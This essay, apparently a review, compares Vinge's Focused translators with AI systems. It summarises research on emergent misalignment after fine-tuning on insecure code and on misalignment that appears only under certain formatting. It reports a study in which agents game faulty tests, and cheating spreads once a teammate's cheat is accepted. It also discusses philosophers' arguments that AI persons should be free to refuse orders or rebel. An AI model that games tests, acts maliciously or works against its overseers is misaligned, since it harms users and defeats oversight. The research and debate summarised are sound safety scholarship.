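In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk on the study he co-wrote, Evans (2025) described the comparisons that make the study convincing. A model trained on secure code showed no misalignment, and one trained on insecure code showed almost none when the requests gave a reason for wanting it, such as teaching. So the flawed code alone was not enough, and it mattered that the code would harm a user who had not asked for it. The model trained on insecure code without such a reason still refused most harmful requests, so the training had not simply removed its safeguards.

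Evans's tentative explanation was that a malicious assistant would be more likely than an ordinary helpful one to write such code, so each training step that makes the code more probable also makes the assistant a little more malicious. The model could fit the training data by becoming malicious only about code, but no example rewards it for staying decent elsewhere.

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, disagreed. He thought training on insecure code wears away a model's earlier safety training and lets older behaviour return. When he gave three versions of a model the same murderous reply, the version trained on insecure code assigned it about the same probability as the version that had never had safety training. But Evans reported that models without safety training also become misaligned when trained on insecure code. These models have no safety training to lose, so erosion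 can't be the whole explanation.

The broad effect is less mysterious than it first seemed. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, asked whether they could predict which questions would bring it out. They measured how far each of 822 chatbot prompts lay from the training examples inside the original model, before any fine-tuning. The distance was

1 − cos θ

where θ is the angle between the model's internal representation of the prompt and the average for the training examples. They sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the results in groups of up to twenty. The further away a group was, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answers were, with an average correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and training data. A perfect inverse ranking would give −1.

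So developers can partly predict what narrow training will do if they know the training data and can look inside the model. It is harder to be sure that they have repaired the damage, because a model that passes a test of ordinary questions may still give misaligned answers to other prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tried a remedy that other researchers had proposed, mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but the figure rose to 22.3% when they told it to format its answers like code.

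Some of the reported recoveries may not be real either. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) seemed to cure a misaligned model with just forty good examples, and the model then resisted further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again.

These experiments differ from Focus because fine-tuning gives a model a new habit but leaves it able to discuss marriage, history and other subjects, whereas Focus suppresses a person's other interests. A chess program is predictable because it can only play chess. But Trixia has lost interest in most of the world and still understands it well enough to deceive people, and a fine-tuned language model can likewise do far more than its latest training covered. In both cases, the owner has narrowed the mind's attention and mistaken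 this for a limit on its abilities.

### What agents learn from each other

The Emergents' translators work as a team, and AI agents increasingly do too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how teamwork affects agents' honesty. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could submit an honest solution, report the test, or break its instructions by writing code only to pass the test.

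In the main setting, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated when they could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one cheated anyway. A warning from an honest agent worked well if it came before any cheat had been accepted, and poorly afterwards. Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

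Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem had a faulty test, so the figures don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work. The experiments show that a manager can test each agent alone, find almost nothing wrong and still end up with a dishonest team. Reynolt would have had the same difficulty if she had examined her translators one at a time.

Nancy Lebovitz's idea of asking several Focused people the same question separately would help here, but it works differently for machines. Suppose three translators each get 1% of sentences wrong. If their mistakes are independent, at least two of them will be wrong about the same sentence only 0.03% of the time. But if a program has the same error rate and always gives the same answer to the same question, three identical copies will all be wrong about the same 1% of sentences. Copying also has an advantage,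 because developers can test a copy on thousands of invented situations before they trust it with a real one. Reynolt could not test Trixia this way because there was only one of her.

The Focused also start out as complete human beings and have things taken away by the technicians, whereas language models start with nothing and learn from human writing. This makes the models less alien than a machine designed from scratch, since they learn human characters as well as grammar. Researchers at OpenAI concluded that fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens a "misaligned persona" the model had already learned, though Li and colleagues dispute this.

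The most important difference is that everyone in the novel knows, or could know, that the Focused are people, whereas nobody knows whether any AI system is a person.

### Machines that want to serve

In 1993 Vinge imagined a willing slave, a machine that was a person and enjoyed serving people, but he didn't ask whether it would be wrong to build one. The philosopher Steve Petersen argued in *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007) that it could be permissible. A robot built to love doing laundry gets what it wants by doing laundry, and its makers haven't overruled any earlier wishes, because it had none. Human beings didn't choose their basic desires either, and we don't usually think this makes them slaves to evolution or their parents. In *Designing People to Serve* (2012), Petersen accepted that the same reasoning would apply to servants made of flesh and blood.

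His argument would help a society that grew its translators from birth, but not the Emergents, who Focused people with lives of their own.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza opposed this view in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020). They imagined a conscious probe designed to dive into the sun for science and die in ecstasy. The probe does not object, but they thought its makers had wronged it by creating it to value its own life so little. They wanted any AI with the moral standing of a person to have self-respect and the freedom to question the values its makers gave it.

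Petersen's supporters can reply that the probe would not have existed on any other terms. Schwitzgebel and Garza had already answered this in a 2015 paper, with the example of a couple who would only have a child if they could kill him painlessly whenever they liked, and who kill him when he is nine. The couple can't excuse themselves by saying that he had nine good years he would otherwise have missed.

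That case shows that creating someone doesn't entitle you to do anything you like to them afterwards. It less clearly settles the matter of the laundry robot, which nobody kills and which may have a long and pleasant life. The objection about freedom seems stronger. Adam Bales's *Against Willing Servitude* (2025) argues that designing AIs with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. On this view, the trouble is that somebody shaped the servant's wishes for his own convenience, and the servant's contentment is a product of the same design.

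In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* (2025), Schwitzgebel argued that a person with proper self-respect must be prepared to refuse orders, and even to rebel if oppressed badly enough, and so can't be perfectly safe. Developers who want complete obedience therefore have a reason to make sure they are not building persons. Schwitzgebel and Garza advise against building machines whose moral standing is unclear.

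Readers of the novel may find it easy to agree with Schwitzgebel, because they are glad when the translators turn on Nau. They would probably feel differently about an AI that secretly worked against a hospital. Even owners who treat their machines well have no way to build ones that would rebel only against people who deserve it.

### Did the novel influence AI safety research?

There is good evidence that Vinge influenced the field. The Singularity Institute took its name from the idea he made famous, and Yudkowsky has said that he found his vocation as a teenager while reading Vinge on the Singularity. Researchers at the institute later used "Vingean reflection" to name the problem of how an AI can trust a successor whose decisions it is not clever enough to predict. The phrase comes from Vinge's remarks about how hard it is to write characters smarter than oneself.

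None of this comes from Focus. Yudkowsky evidently knew *A Deepness in the Sky* within months of its publication, since he compared smart dust with its localizers in 1999, but he was discussing surveillance. In the tool AI debate, he mentioned Vinge as someone who had not proposed the idea. The LessWrong essay compares the Focused with language models that already existed, so it is evidence that the novel offers a useful comparison, not that anyone learned from it. Karnofsky argued from Google Maps. Drexler did use a translator as his example, but he chose it because he thought it was safe.
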